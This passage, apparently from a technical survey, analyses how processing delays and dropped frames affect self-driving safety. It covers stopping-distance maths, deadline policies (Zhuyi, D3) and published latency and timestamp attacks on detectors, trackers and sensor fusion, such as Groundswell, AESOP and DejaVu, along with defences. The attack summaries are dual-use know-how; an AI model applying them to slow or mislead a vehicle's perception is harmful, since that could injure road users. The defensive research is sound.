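The percentages include any detections that were wrong or irrelevant, so they do not show how many real road users the car would miss. A low confidence score often means that an object is partly hidden or the image is blurred, so a cap that keeps the most confident boxes would tend to discard a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van before a lorry in full view.

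A developer can avoid most of this loss if the hardware has enough spare capacity. Suppose the tracker can process 100 boxes within its deadline and the busiest streets produce 60. A cap of 80 would discard nothing in ordinary traffic and still let the tracker meet its deadline during an attack, provided the list has a suitable cap too. If the tracker can process only 40 boxes in time, any cap that meets the deadline will discard real objects on busy streets. The car then needs a faster processor, a simpler tracker or a lower speed in dense traffic.

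Even a well-chosen cap limits only the amount of work. An attacker who knows that the system keeps the most confident boxes could try to give false objects higher scores than real ones, so that only false objects are kept. Exempting pedestrians and cyclists from the cap would prevent false objects from displacing them, but the attacker could then create false pedestrians, which the cap would not limit.

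## How much delay a moving car can tolerate

The 33 ms deadline in many tests of driving software comes from the camera's frame rate. The delay a moving car can safely tolerate depends instead on its speed, its brakes and the distance to whatever is in the way. If that delay is usually long, the car can safely wait for most slow frames, but when it is short, waiting can cause a collision.

### Delay and stopping distance

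A car that has to stop first travels at full speed while its computers and brakes respond, and only then slows down. With speed *v*, total delay *t* and constant deceleration *a*,

stopping distance = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and braking firmly at 6 m/s² covers 33.3 metres between the start of braking and stopping. Every 100 ms of delay before braking adds 2 metres.

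Suppose the car could just have stopped in front of an obstacle, but a slow frame postpones the braking by a further time *δ*. The car then has *vδ* less road to brake on, and it hits the obstacle at a speed of

√(2*avδ*)

A car travelling at 20 m/s hits the obstacle at 4.9 m/s after 100 ms of extra delay and at 11 m/s after 500 ms. Because impact speed grows with the square root of the delay, the first 100 ms raises it more than any later 100 ms. Once *δ* reaches *v*/(2*a*), or 1.67 seconds in this example, the car hits the obstacle without braking.

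| Speed | Braking distance | Extra distance per 100 ms | Impact speed after 100 ms | Impact speed after 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 2.1 m | 0.5 m | 2.4 m/s | 5 m/s (no braking) |
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 8.3 m | 1 m | 3.5 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 33.3 m | 2 m | 4.9 m/s | 11.0 m/s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 75 m | 3 m | 6.0 m/s | 13.4 m/s |

These are the worst cases, in which the car had no distance to spare. If a stationary obstacle comes into view at distance *s*, the total delay the car can tolerate is

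(*s* − *v*²/(2*a*)) / *v*

At 20 m/s, the car can take up to 1.33 seconds to respond to an obstacle 60 metres away and still stop in time. This falls to 333 ms at 40 metres and 83 ms at 35 metres. Below 33.3 metres, even an instant response is too late. Responding in 33 ms instead of 100 ms therefore prevents a collision only if the obstacle appears between 34.0 and 35.3 metres ahead. Most obstacles appear outside this narrow band, but an attacker can choose a place near a blind corner where obstacles come into view late.

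Delay also matters when a collision is unavoidable. If the obstacle appears 25 metres ahead, the car hits it at 10 m/s with an instant response and at 14.8 m/s with a 500 ms response. A test that only counts collisions would give both responses the same score.

Driving slightly slower lets the car tolerate a much longer delay. With an obstacle 40 metres away, reducing the speed from 20 to 18 m/s raises the tolerable delay from 333 to 722 ms, because braking distance is proportional to the square of the speed. A wet road reduces the tolerable delay. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 66.7 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so it cannot stop for an obstacle 60 metres away.

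Steering usually tolerates short delays better. A car that enters a bend of radius *R* and steers late by *δ* drifts outwards by roughly (*vδ*)²/(2*R*) before it begins to correct. For a 200-metre bend at 20 m/s, the drift is 1 centimetre after 100 ms, 25 centimetres after 500 ms and 1 metre after 1 second.

### Zhuyi's lowest safe frame rate

In *Zhuyi* (2022), Hsiao, Hari and colleagues at Harvard and Nvidia turned this kind of arithmetic into a program that estimates, moment by moment, how slowly a car could process each camera's images without a collision. The program uses the current position, speed and acceleration of the car and every road user around it, along with their predicted paths.

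For each road user, the program tries processing latencies from one second downwards and keeps the longest one that lets the car brake in time. The car must use no more than 90% of the available distance, and by the end it must be moving no faster than 90% of the other road user's speed. The program assumes a braking deceleration of at least 4.9 m/s². It takes the reaction time to be

*t*<sub>*r*</sub> = *l* + *K*(*l* − *l*<sub>0</sub>)

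where *l* is the latency under test, *l*<sub>0</sub> is the current latency and *K* is the number of frames that the perception software needs to confirm an object. Hsiao and colleagues set *K* to 5. Each extra millisecond of latency therefore adds six milliseconds to the reaction time, because the delay affects the confirming frames too.

A car travelling at 20 m/s with a current latency of 33 ms is 60 metres from a stopped lorry. The 10% margin leaves 54 metres, of which braking uses 41. The car covers the other 13 metres in 0.66 seconds, which is the time available to react. The longest latency that fits within that time is about 138 ms. The simple formula, with harder braking and no margins, gave a limit of 1.33 seconds. Much of the difference comes from the need to detect the lorry in several frames.

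Each camera has to be fast enough for the most urgent road user it can see, so the program uses the shortest tolerable latency among the road users in that camera's view. It then takes the reciprocal of that latency as the lowest safe frame rate, which is correct only if the system finishes one frame before it starts the next.

Hsiao and colleagues tested the estimates in nine simulated scenarios on a three-lane road, using Nvidia's driving software. They ran each scenario ten times at each of several fixed rates between 1 and 30 frames per second and recorded the lowest rate without a collision. Six of the nine scenarios illustrate the range of these lowest rates.

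| Scenario | Speed | Lowest collision-free rate | Highest estimate | Peak share of frames needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle | 32 km/h | 2 per second | 7 per second | 12% |
| The same, faster | 64 km/h | 6 per second | 11.7 per second | 36% |
| Car cuts in | 113 km/h | under 1 per second | 7.3 per second | 12% |
| Car cuts in much closer | 97 km/h | 3 per second | 6.9 per second | 10% |
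| Car 50 metres ahead brakes to a stop | 113 km/h | under 1 per second | 8 per second | 36% |
| Cars change lanes to the right and behind | 64 km/h | under 1 per second | 1 per second | 3% |

Speed alone was a poor predictor of the frame rate the car needed. At 64 km/h, it needed six frames per second when an obstacle suddenly appeared, but at 113 km/h it needed less than one when following another car, because the car in front also needed room to stop. In every scenario, the estimates were above the lowest frame rate that avoided a collision, sometimes by a factor of seven or more.

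The best-known result is that the car needed at most 36% of the frames that a system running at 30 frames per second per camera processes. Hsiao and colleagues got this figure by adding the estimated rates for three cameras, which peaked at a total of 32 out of a possible 90 frames per second. They did not drive the car with a different rate for each camera, because their test software required the same rate for all of them. But their fixed-rate runs support the result, since no scenario needed more than about six frames per second per camera, a fifth of the full rate.

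In the fast scenario with the hidden obstacle, the front camera could take 167 ms per frame at the tightest moments, while the side cameras could take at least 500 ms. When a car cut in at 113 km/h with nobody alongside, the side cameras could take a full second. This supports waiting for slow side-camera images more often than for slow front-camera images, and suggests that a single deadline for all cameras wastes computing power.

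These findings depend on perception being correct. Hsiao and colleagues left uncertain detections, hidden objects and objects not yet detected for future work, although pedestrians who have not yet been detected are most at risk from a delay. They also did not test bad weather or attacks. The program can run in under 2 ms, but in a moving car it relies on the same list of objects that a slow frame delays, so an attack on perception can also make its estimate out of date.

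### Fewer chances to see a pedestrian

*Zhuyi* is one of several attempts to link perception speed to safety. Hsiao and colleagues cite an earlier one, Suraksha, which suggested that ten frames per second was enough for a car with one camera in the scenarios it covered. Liu and colleagues later used simpler rules to choose frames in PP-DNN.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) adds detection errors to the calculation. It divides total latency into perception time and response time. The car travels farther during a longer response, as in the stopping formula, while a longer perception time leaves fewer frames in which to detect a person. If the detector has an independent probability *p* of finding the person in each frame, it needs 1/*p* frames on average.

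Suppose a pedestrian is visible for one second before the car has to brake, and the detector finds pedestrians in 70% of frames. At 100 ms per frame it gets ten attempts, and the chance of missing all ten is about six in a million. At 500 ms it gets two attempts, and the chance of missing both is 9%. Real misses tend to cluster, because a pedestrian half hidden by a van in one frame is usually still hidden in the next, so the real chance at 100 ms is far higher than six in a million. The comparison still shows why a car may need a higher frame rate than braking alone would require.

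The same model also includes position errors. If the detector places a pedestrian half a metre further away than they are, the car loses up to half a metre of its safe distance, which at 20 m/s equals 25 ms of delay.

### Where published time budgets come from

Researchers who test driving software usually choose a single time budget, somewhere between 30 and 500 ms. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues used the 33 ms interval between camera frames. *Beyond Planning* allows 50 ms because its control loop runs 20 times per second, and perception takes about 16 ms of that. Both budgets are set to keep the software in step with a camera or controller, and neither is based on how soon a car would hit something.

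*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi) gives the strictest figure, stating that cars at automation Levels 4 and 5 need perception results in under 30 ms. The paper's only source for this is a 2023 industry article from GSA Forum.

The 100 ms limit has little more support. *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which divides the work between the car and a remote server, simply sets 100 ms as the maximum in some of its experiments. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) attributes a 100 ms limit to the standard SAE J2735 and counts anything from 100 to 200 ms as near real time. That standard defines messages that vehicles exchange with each other and with roadside equipment, so it is weak support for a limit on camera processing.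 The rule of one update per metre has the advantage of depending on speed, and at 20 m/s it allows only 50 ms.

The most lenient budgets, 100 to 500 ms, led Monteuuis and colleagues to call attacks on NMS in their current form "just fantasy" in *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025).

The choice of latency budget can decide whether an attack counts as a success. The Groundswell attack by Xia and colleagues raised the processing time of a YOLOv5 detector on a desktop GPU from 15.2 to 41.4 ms, which exceeds a budget of 30 or 33 ms but not one of 50 or 100 ms. Under a stealthier version, which left 64% of the original detections in place, the detector took 24.0 ms and met all four budgets. YOLOv8 and YOLOv11 stayed below 21 ms even under the strongest version. At 20 m/s, a car travels about half a metre in the 26 ms added in the worst case. The version that caused this delay also hid 82% of the objects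 the detector had originally found, which is probably the greater danger.

A car's automation level does not determine how much delay it can tolerate. The levels, defined by the engineering body SAE, describe how a human and a machine share the driving. At Level 4 the car drives itself under certain conditions, and at Level 5 it does so everywhere. A campus shuttle travelling at 5 m/s and a robotaxi on a motorway at 30 m/s can both be Level 4, but the shuttle needs 2 metres to brake and the robotaxi needs 75. Gu and colleagues make the same point in their survey, adding that the acceptable latency also depends on the sensors, the system's design and how it controls the car.

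Developers of working driving software are more cautious about giving a number. Autoware, an open-source driving system, lists reference values for its own software in *Defining temporal performance metrics on components*.

| Part of the system | Updates per second | Time between updates |
|---|---|---|
| Perception results sent to planning | 10 | 100 ms |
| Planned path | 10 | 100 ms |
| Estimate of the car's own position | 50 | 20 ms |
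| Control commands | 33 | 30 ms |

The developers observed these rates while running the software's tutorial and state that they are not requirements. The list gives no values for response time, the delay from sensor to result. The developers explain that a sufficient level is hard to define because it varies with the product and driving conditions. Response time cannot be inferred from the update rate, which does not show how old each result is. But the list shows that a planner in real driving software may receive new objects only every 100 ms, so a perception program that finishes in 30 ms does not by itself make the car respond that quickly.

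### From a slowed step to a missed deadline

An attack usually slows one step of the computation, and the other steps take as long as before. In their survey, Gu and colleagues derive how far the attack must slow that step to make the whole system late. Let

- *T* be the ordinary time for the whole computation;
- *f* be the share of *T* that the attacked step normally takes;
- *A* be the factor by which the attack slows that step;
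- *D* be the deadline, counted from the same starting point as *T*.

The attacked step now takes *AfT*, and the rest still takes (1 − *f*)*T*. The whole computation is therefore 1 + *f*(*A* − 1) times as long as before, and it misses its deadline only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

Suppose the computation normally takes 40 ms, the deadline is 100 ms and the attacked step takes a tenth of the computation time. That step normally takes 4 ms and the others take 36 ms, which leaves 64 ms for it before the deadline. To make the computation miss the deadline, the attack has to slow the step by a factor of more than 16. This factor changes considerably if the deadline is different or the step takes a larger share of the time.

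| Deadline | Slowdown needed if the step takes 10% of the time | Slowdown needed if it takes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | already late | already late |
| 50 ms | 3.5× | 1.5× |
| 100 ms | 16× | 4× |
| 500 ms | 116× | 24× |

The Groundswell measurements agree fairly well with the formula. NMS normally took 1.7 of the 15.2 ms, so an attack has to slow it 9.7-fold to exceed a 30 ms budget and 51-fold to exceed a 100 ms budget. The strongest version slowed it 18-fold, exceeding only the 30 ms budget, while the stealthier version slowed it 6.8-fold and exceeded neither. According to the survey, SlowTrack made the tracking step 453.8 times as slow on average but the whole pipeline only 28.4 times as slow, which implies that tracking normally took about 6% of the time. A 28.4-fold slowdown would still turn 40 ms into more than a second.

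A developer can time NMS at its maximum number of boxes and compare the slowdown with the threshold. If the slowdown is smaller, no image can make the computation late through NMS alone.

The deadline in the formula can also be set by the car's speed and its distance from an obstacle. A car travelling at 20 m/s has 333 ms to respond to an obstacle 40 metres away. If the brakes and their electronics use 150 ms of this, 183 ms remain for the computation, and the step in the example would have to become about 37 times as slow to miss the deadline. With the obstacle 45 metres away, it would have to become about 99 times as slow. An attack that makes the step 50 times as slow would cause a collision at 40 metres but not at 45.

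The formula assumes the steps run one after another and only one of them slows down. Steps that run in parallel can hide some of the delay, but steps that share a processor can slow each other. Queues can also add more delay than the formula predicts. The survey describes an attack that raised demand on a shared cloud service only 2.16-fold. Because the service was already near capacity, the delay for the slowest 1% of ordinary requests grew 2.26-fold to 12.8-fold.

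### Measuring one car's tolerance

To find out how much delay a car can tolerate, its developers must first measure how much it already has. *PLM-Net* (2024), a method for correcting late steering, suggests synchronising the clocks of the sensors, computers, communication links and actuators, so that developers can calculate delays by subtracting timestamps. Autoware's developers recommend two tracing tools, CARET and ros2_tracing, for measuring the delay along a chosen path through the software. If a sensor provides no timestamp, they measure from when its data reaches Autoware, which leaves out the sensor's own delay.

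Developers should report more than an average. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting how slack varies, how late the most delayed results are, how many deadlines the system misses in a row and how long it takes to recover after an attack. Developers should collect these figures on busy streets and hot hardware as well as on a test bench. They should also record how much of the total time each step takes, because the slowdown formula depends on it.

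The stopping formula also needs measurements of the braking distance on dry, wet and icy roads, and of the distance at which the software confirms a pedestrian, a cyclist or a stopped car, including at night and when something partly hides them. If the software first recognises a pedestrian at 40 metres, the car has far less time to stop than it would at 80 metres, where the camera could in principle show one.

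Finally, the developers can add delay to the whole system in simulation and increase it until the car hits something or leaves its lane. *PLM-Net* injects delay this way, as a single total between perception and steering. A single total is enough to find the limit but doesn't show which component to speed up. The simulation has to include the car's actual controller, because the controller largely determined how well the *Beyond Planning* car handled slow perception. The test should also record impact speeds and repeat each run, because simulation results vary. If the test showed, for example, that a car stayed safe with 300 ms of delay at 40 km/h but only 80 ms at 70 km/h, its software could shorten the deadline as the car sped up, or slow the car when results began to arrive late.

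## What a dropped frame costs compared with a late one

While the processor works on a slow frame, the planner must rely on an older result, whether the system eventually finishes the frame or drops it. How old that result becomes depends on the policy and on how many slow frames arrive in a row.

### One slow frame, then twenty

Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 100 ms to a processor that handles one frame at a time. An ordinary frame takes 60 ms to process and a slow one takes 250 ms. When all frames are ordinary, each result is 60 ms old when it arrives and 160 ms old when the next one replaces it.

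Now suppose the frame captured at time zero is slow. The newest result comes from the frame captured 100 ms earlier.

- With a cutoff at 100 ms, the system abandons the slow frame just as the next one arrives. The new frame is ready at 160 ms, when the old result is 260 ms old.
- Without a cutoff, the slow frame is ready at 250 ms, when the old result is 350 ms old.

Dropping is better here by 90 ms, which at 20 m/s is 1.8 metres of travel.

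If 20 slow frames arrive in a row, the cutoff abandons all of them. The first ordinary frame arrives after two seconds, and its result is ready at 2,060 ms. By then the planner's newest result is from a frame captured 2,160 ms earlier, and the car has travelled 43 metres since that capture.

A system that finishes each frame it starts and then takes the newest one does much better. It finishes the first frame at 250 ms, then takes the frame captured at 200 ms and finishes it at 500 ms. It skips 12 of the 20 slow frames but delivers a result every 250 ms, and the newest result is never more than 550 ms old.

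A first-come queue is the worst of the three. It processes every frame and falls 150 ms further behind with each slow one, so its newest result is up to 3.2 seconds old. It does not catch up until about 9.6 seconds after the first slow frame arrived.

| Slow frames in a row | Greatest age, drop at 100 ms | Greatest age, finish and take the newest | Greatest age, first-come queue |
|---|---|---|---|
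| 1 | 260 ms | 350 ms | 350 ms |
| 2 | 360 ms | 350 ms | 500 ms |
| 3 | 460 ms | 500 ms | 650 ms |
| 4 | 560 ms | 500 ms | 800 ms |
| 10 | 1,160 ms | 550 ms | 1,700 ms |
| 20 | 2,160 ms | 550 ms | 3,200 ms |

Dropping is clearly better for a single slow frame, roughly equal for two or three, and worse from four onwards. In general, let frames arrive every *T*, ordinary frames take *c* and slow frames take *S*. If the cutoff equals *T*, the greatest age after *n* slow frames is

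(*n* + 1)*T* + *c*

with dropping, and at most

2*S* + *T*

with finishing. A frame can wait up to *T* before the processor takes it, then needs *S* to finish, and its result remains the newest for another *S*. The second formula does not contain *n*, so a longer run of slow frames does no further harm.

It does contain *S*, however. If slow frames took two seconds instead of 250 ms, finishing one would leave the planner with a result 2.1 seconds old, compared with 260 ms if the frame were dropped. A run would have to last about 40 frames before finishing was reliably better.

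When the first frame overruns, it is not yet known how many more will. One compromise is to drop the first slow frame, then let every later frame finish until one is on time. In the example, the greatest age is then 260 ms for a single slow frame and 550 ms for a run of 20. But with exactly two slow frames it is 450 ms, about 100 ms more than under either simpler rule.

Forecasting widens the gap between the policies in a long run. If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s² and the system assumes constant speed, the predicted position is off by about 0.45 metres after 550 ms and by 7 metres after 2,160 ms.

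### What the brakes and steering do meanwhile

Control engineers face the same choice with the software that computes steering and braking commands. They can stop a late job (Kill), let it finish and skip the next (Skip-Next), or queue the jobs. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) defines Skip-Next as giving a late job a new deadline one period later and starting the next job only then. With a 100 ms period, a 250 ms job therefore delays the next start to 300 ms. This leaves the processor idle for 50 ms, but in the example the greatest age in a long run is still 550 ms.

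The brakes and steering still need an instruction until a new command arrives. Xu and colleagues describe two rules, Hold, which repeats the last command, and Zero, which sets the command to zero. Hold often needs no extra software. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) explains that the actuator reads its command from a buffer, and a late job leaves the previous value there.

Neither rule is always safer. In a bend, Hold keeps the wheels turned, while Zero straightens them and can send the car out of its lane. During an emergency stop, Zero releases the brakes, and half a second of this at 10 m/s adds about 5 metres to the stopping distance. But if the last command was to accelerate at 2 m/s², Hold makes the car 4.3 m/s faster after 2,160 ms.

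Engineers use weakly-hard constraints to describe which missed deadlines a system can tolerate. One kind requires at least *m* of any *K* consecutive jobs to finish on time, and another limits how many jobs in a row may be late. The usual aim is stability, meaning the car returns to its intended path after a disturbance.

*Convergence Rate Abstractions for Weakly-Hard Real-Time Control* (2019) gives a sufficient condition for stability under the first kind of constraint. Suppose a bound on the car's error shrinks by a factor *ρ*<sub>0</sub> whenever the controller runs normally and changes by a factor *ρ*<sub>1</sub> whenever it skips a run. The loop is stable if

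*ρ*<sub>0</sub><sup>*m*</sup> × *ρ*<sub>1</sub><sup>*K*−*m*</sup> < 1

For example, if *ρ*<sub>0</sub> = 0.8 and *ρ*<sub>1</sub> = 1.1, three normal runs in every ten give a product of 0.998, so the system is just stable. Two in ten give 1.37, so the condition no longer guarantees stability.

Even the stable case allows seven misses in a row, during which the bound nearly doubles. A car 30 centimetres from the centre of its lane could drift to 58 centimetres before it began to recover. Xu and colleagues therefore consider stability insufficient for safety.

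Under Kill, 20 slow frames cause 20 misses in a row, and the same controller's error bound grows 6.7-fold. Under Skip-Next, one command is produced every three periods, which gives a product of 0.97, so the controller appears stable. But this calculation treats a command based on data that is 250 ms old as a normal run, which makes Skip-Next look better than it is.

Two related methods suit other aims. If the pattern of hits and misses is known in advance, *Leveraging Weakly-hard Constraints for Improving System Fault Tolerance* (2020) checks whether the eigenvalues of the matrices that describe the loop all lie inside the unit circle, in which case errors die out. But an attacker need not follow a known pattern. *Exploring The Resilience of Control Execution Skips against False Data Injection Attacks* (2022) requires the system to settle within a set time after a disturbance, so a minimum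 share of runs must be normal. If that share is 55%, at least six jobs in any pattern of ten have to run.

*Real-Time scheduling* also notes that tolerating some missed deadlines can improve control. One reason is that a controller can run more often if it does not reserve time for its slowest run.

These results apply more directly to steering than to avoiding obstacles. In many cars, the controller runs separately from perception and can keep following the last planned path while a camera frame is late. The equations describe how well it follows that path, but they do not cover a pedestrian who steps onto it during the misses.

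### D3's changing deadlines

A fixed 100 ms cutoff takes no account of what is happening on the road. *D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) lets the deadline change with the scene, and shows why by comparing a fast detector with an accurate one. At 7 m/s, the car needs 7.7 metres to stop with the fast detector and 11.1 metres with the accurate one, so only the fast one lets it stop in time if a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead. At 17 m/s, the car needs 43.4 metres to stop with the fast detector, which recognises a pedestrian only from 40 metres, so it can't stop in time. The accurate detector recognises one from 72 metres.

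The deadline policy estimates the car's stopping distance from its speed and reaction time. The reaction time is the current computing time plus the time to receive eight sensor readings, which are enough to predict where other road users are going. If the car would end up close to someone, the policy shortens the deadline. It can also divide the deadline among detection, prediction and planning, and each then uses the most accurate method that normally finishes within its share. The available detectors took between 20 and 262 ms.

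When a component still misses its deadline, the system starts a handler, a short program that supplies a substitute result. For example, the planner's handler can send the previous path again, shifted to the car's current position. The developer chooses what happens to the late job:

- Abort stops it, and the handler repairs any half-finished data;
- Continue lets it run beside the handler, so that later frames can build on its better result.

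The Continue policy gives the planner a prompt answer without discarding the slow one, but the late job takes up processor time that the next frame may need. A component can also start without a late input. In one example, the planner waits 30 ms for the traffic-light detector and then plans with the obstacles alone. This is safe only if the planner treats the missing lights as unknown rather than assuming they are green.

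Gog and colleagues drove a simulated car over a difficult 50 km course under four arrangements.

| How the software ran | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule based on the longest running times | 78 |
| Each component runs to the end once its inputs arrive | 36 |
| Best fixed deadline, with handlers | 34 |
| Changing deadline, with handlers | 25 |

The changing deadline had 68% fewer collisions than the fixed schedule and 26% fewer than the best fixed deadline. The middle two rows come closest to comparing waiting with a cutoff, and they differ by only two collisions. If collisions occurred independently, chance could easily produce that difference, and perhaps the one between 34 and 25.

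Slow computations were also rare. Without handlers, the car missed only 0.6% of its deadlines for the whole computation. So choosing a detector that suits the scene probably matters more than handling occasional misses, but the experiment provides little evidence about long runs of slow frames.

No fixed deadline suited both of the two staged scenes. In the first, a person walked out from behind a truck. In the second, the car had to stop behind a partly hidden motorcycle in a traffic jam. The table gives the speed at impact, where zero means no collision.

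| Deadline | Person behind truck, car at 12 m/s | Traffic jam, car at 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 125 ms | 5.2 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
| 200 ms | 0 | 7.7 m/s |
| 250 ms | 4.3 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 400 ms | 6.6 m/s | 0 |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m/s | 0 |
| Changing | 0 | 0 |

At the 125 ms setting, the car hit the person because its detector recognised them only at 12 metres, while the slower detectors recognised them at 20 metres. Braking limited what changing the deadline could achieve. When travelling at 13 m/s, the car still hit the person, with an impact speed of 8.7 m/s.

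In these tests the policy adjusted only the detector, and nobody attacked the system. Like *Zhuyi*, the policy relies on the object list that a slow frame delays.

### When buffers discard the detections

A system may also have to drop objects within a frame, when one component passes on more of them than the next can process. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked a traffic-monitoring system of this kind. Its detector sends each person to a face recogniser and each car to a number-plate reader, which needs about 32 times as much computation per object as the face recogniser. The attack slightly changes each image so that the detector reports hundreds of false cars. Because it targets the branch that needs the most computation, it can create far more work than an attack that only increases the number of detections.

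They ran ten attacked images through a version of the system built from trained models.

| Defence | Images per second | Requests to the plate reader | Requests dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, no defence | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, higher confidence threshold | 0.009 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, higher threshold and batching | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
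| Attack, batching and bounded buffers | 0.354 | 9,315 | 96.7% |
| Attack, all three | 0.396 | 5,576 | 96.4% |

A bounded buffer holds a limited number of waiting objects and discards any that arrive when it is full. Without these buffers, throughput collapsed, and the slowest images took about 15 minutes. The buffers restored half to two-thirds of normal speed and discarded nothing on ordinary images.

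Li and colleagues did not count how many real cars the buffer discarded, so their measurements do not quite support their conclusion that a system in this state would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles while its operator saw nearly normal throughput. The undisturbed images produced only six plate requests, so nearly all of the thousands discarded under attack were false. The buffer may well discard real cars at a similar rate, because it does not distinguish them from false ones.

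Even a single attacked image in a set of 100 halved throughput, from 0.662 to 0.319 images per second. Li and colleagues suggest giving each branch a separate work budget, which would act much like an admission cap and also reveal the overload as a missed quota.

The monitoring system is far slower than a car's perception system, even on ordinary images, so its throughput figures do not apply to driving. But the same choice between delaying inputs and dropping them arises in any chain of models where one detector feeds several others.

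### When one sensor is late and the others are not

A car that combines a camera with a laser scanner usually matches each image to a scan by comparing their timestamps. If one sensor's data arrive late but carry a current timestamp, the car combines data from two different moments. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe an attack on this matching step, called DejaVu, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*. Their attacker has access to the car's internal network and disturbs the clocks, forges timestamps or resends old data as new.

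A laser scan one frame old (about 100 ms) reduced the MVXNet detector's precision score for cars from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. A late camera image made almost no difference. The score of a newer detector, BEVFusion, fell from 88.8 to 30.5 with a late scan and to 82.2 with a late image.

Much of the damage to detection seems to come from old laser data, whether or not the camera matches. When both of MVXNet's sensors were one frame late, and therefore agreed with each other, the score was still 9.7. BEVFusion scored 9.6 under the same delay, lower than when only the scan was late. The car moves between scans, and the test requires predicted boxes to overlap the true ones closely. Correcting the old scan for the car's movement might recover part of the loss, but this requires an accurate timestamp.

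Tracking was more sensitive to timing differences between the sensors. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced a standard tracking score from 82.1 to 22.1. The score was still 80.9 when both streams were five frames late, but it fell to 32.4 when each stream's delay varied randomly up to five frames. A car in traffic can move several metres in five frames, so the score probably measures how consistently the tracker follows objects more than how current their positions are.

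In Autoware simulations, a car that received old scans with new timestamps failed to detect an oncoming truck and collided with it head-on. In another run it braked for a vehicle that had already passed, and in a third it lost track of its own position and hit a kerb. Shahriar and colleagues demonstrated these failures but did not measure a collision rate or test a physical car.

A latency attack on a camera detector does not forge timestamps, so the car can still detect that a result is late. It can then correct the result, pair it with the matching scan or discard it. If the software labels the result with the time processing finished, it creates the same error as DejaVu, even without an attacker. A late result is then more dangerous than a missing one, because the planner treats it as current. Shahriar and colleagues recommend signed timestamps, checks that the sensors agree, and more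 cautious driving when confidence is low.

### A closed-loop test to settle the comparison

None of these experiments compares dropping slow frames with finishing them late, using the same car and the same frames. Two recent simulations and test platforms provide parts of such a test.

*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a driving network with constant added delays. With up to 100 ms of added delay, the car completed at least 91.65% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8.35% and collided on at least 83%. Most of the change occurred around 150 ms. During a long run of 250 ms frames, a car like this might crash whether it drops the frames or finishes them late, even though finishing them keeps the newest result much fresher. Other simulated cars, such as those Hsiao and colleagues tested at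 low frame rates, tolerated longer delays.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) treats delay and dropped frames as separate faults, each with its own setting. It reports that the car's course often changes little unless the data are very old. But random drops don't closely mimic a cutoff under attack, because a cutoff can remove many frames in a row.

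A direct comparison would use the same route, traffic, speed and computer for every policy. It would insert runs of 1, 2, 4, 10 and 20 slow frames, some in steady driving and some just as an obstacle appears. The policies would include:

- stopping each frame at the cutoff;
- finishing it and taking the newest;
- dropping only the first slow frame of a run;
- D3's Continue rule.

At least some runs should use images that actually slow the detector, because an artificial pause does not occupy the processor or show how long a GPU takes to stop. All policies should use the same forecasting and fallback. Gu and colleagues list the fallback among the factors that determine whether a slowdown becomes a failure, so a policy with a better fallback could seem safer even if it handled slow frames no better.

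The test should record collisions, impact speeds, the greatest distance from the intended path and any unnecessary stops. For each length of slowdown, it needs about 435 independent runs per policy to distinguish a 5% collision rate from a 10% rate with the usual statistical confidence.

If the collision rates crossed at around four slow frames, as the ages do in the example, a developer could choose a policy based on how long slowdowns are likely to last. If the rates hardly differed at any length, the age of the newest result would be a poor guide to safety, and developers would gain more from improving the fallback than from tuning the cutoff.

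## Whether slow inputs come singly or persist

In the earlier example with 250 ms frames, dropping was better for a single slow frame and worse for about four or more in a row. A developer choosing between dropping and waiting therefore needs to know how many slow frames come in a row, as well as the total number.

Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames per second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1% of them are slow. If slow frames occur independently, a run of four or more happens about once in 2,800 hours of driving. Now suppose that after each slow frame the next one is also slow with probability *q*. The average run then lasts

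1/(1 − *q*)

frames. With *q* = 0.9 and the same 1% of slow frames, each hour contains about 36 runs, and 26 of them last for four frames or more.

### Slow frames in ordinary driving

Crowded scenes probably cause long runs of slow frames, because neighbouring frames show almost the same street. A car moving at 5 m/s takes 10 seconds to pass a 50-metre stretch of busy pavement, and its camera delivers 100 frames in that time. If the detector slows down when more objects are in view, most of those frames will be slow. The differences between streets that Liu and colleagues measured for Faster R-CNN and PINet are consistent with this. A car using YOLOv3, whose timing barely depended on the setting, should have fewer such runs.

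Shared processors can also slow many frames in a row, because the competing programs usually run again for every new image. In the shared-GPU tests by Liu, Dong and colleagues, long gaps between results were normal. An overheated processor can stay slow even longer, until it cools.

*CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports running times for four cooperative perception programs on three desktop GPUs. In cooperative perception, cars exchange processed laser data by radio so that each can detect objects outside its own view. Without an attack, the average times ranged from 18 to 51 ms, and the standard deviations from 33 to 127% of the average. CoAlign on an RTX 3060 Ti had the widest spread, with an average of 37 ms and a standard deviation of about 47 ms. Roughly the same figures would result if 98% of frames took 30 ms and 2% took 380 ms, whether the slow frames came one at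 a time or all together. The average and standard deviation therefore can't show whether slow inputs come singly or persist.

On a Jetson Orin, the same public software took about 300 ms to process an ordinary frame, so a 100 ms cutoff would drop nearly every frame even without an attack.

### A tracker that stays slow

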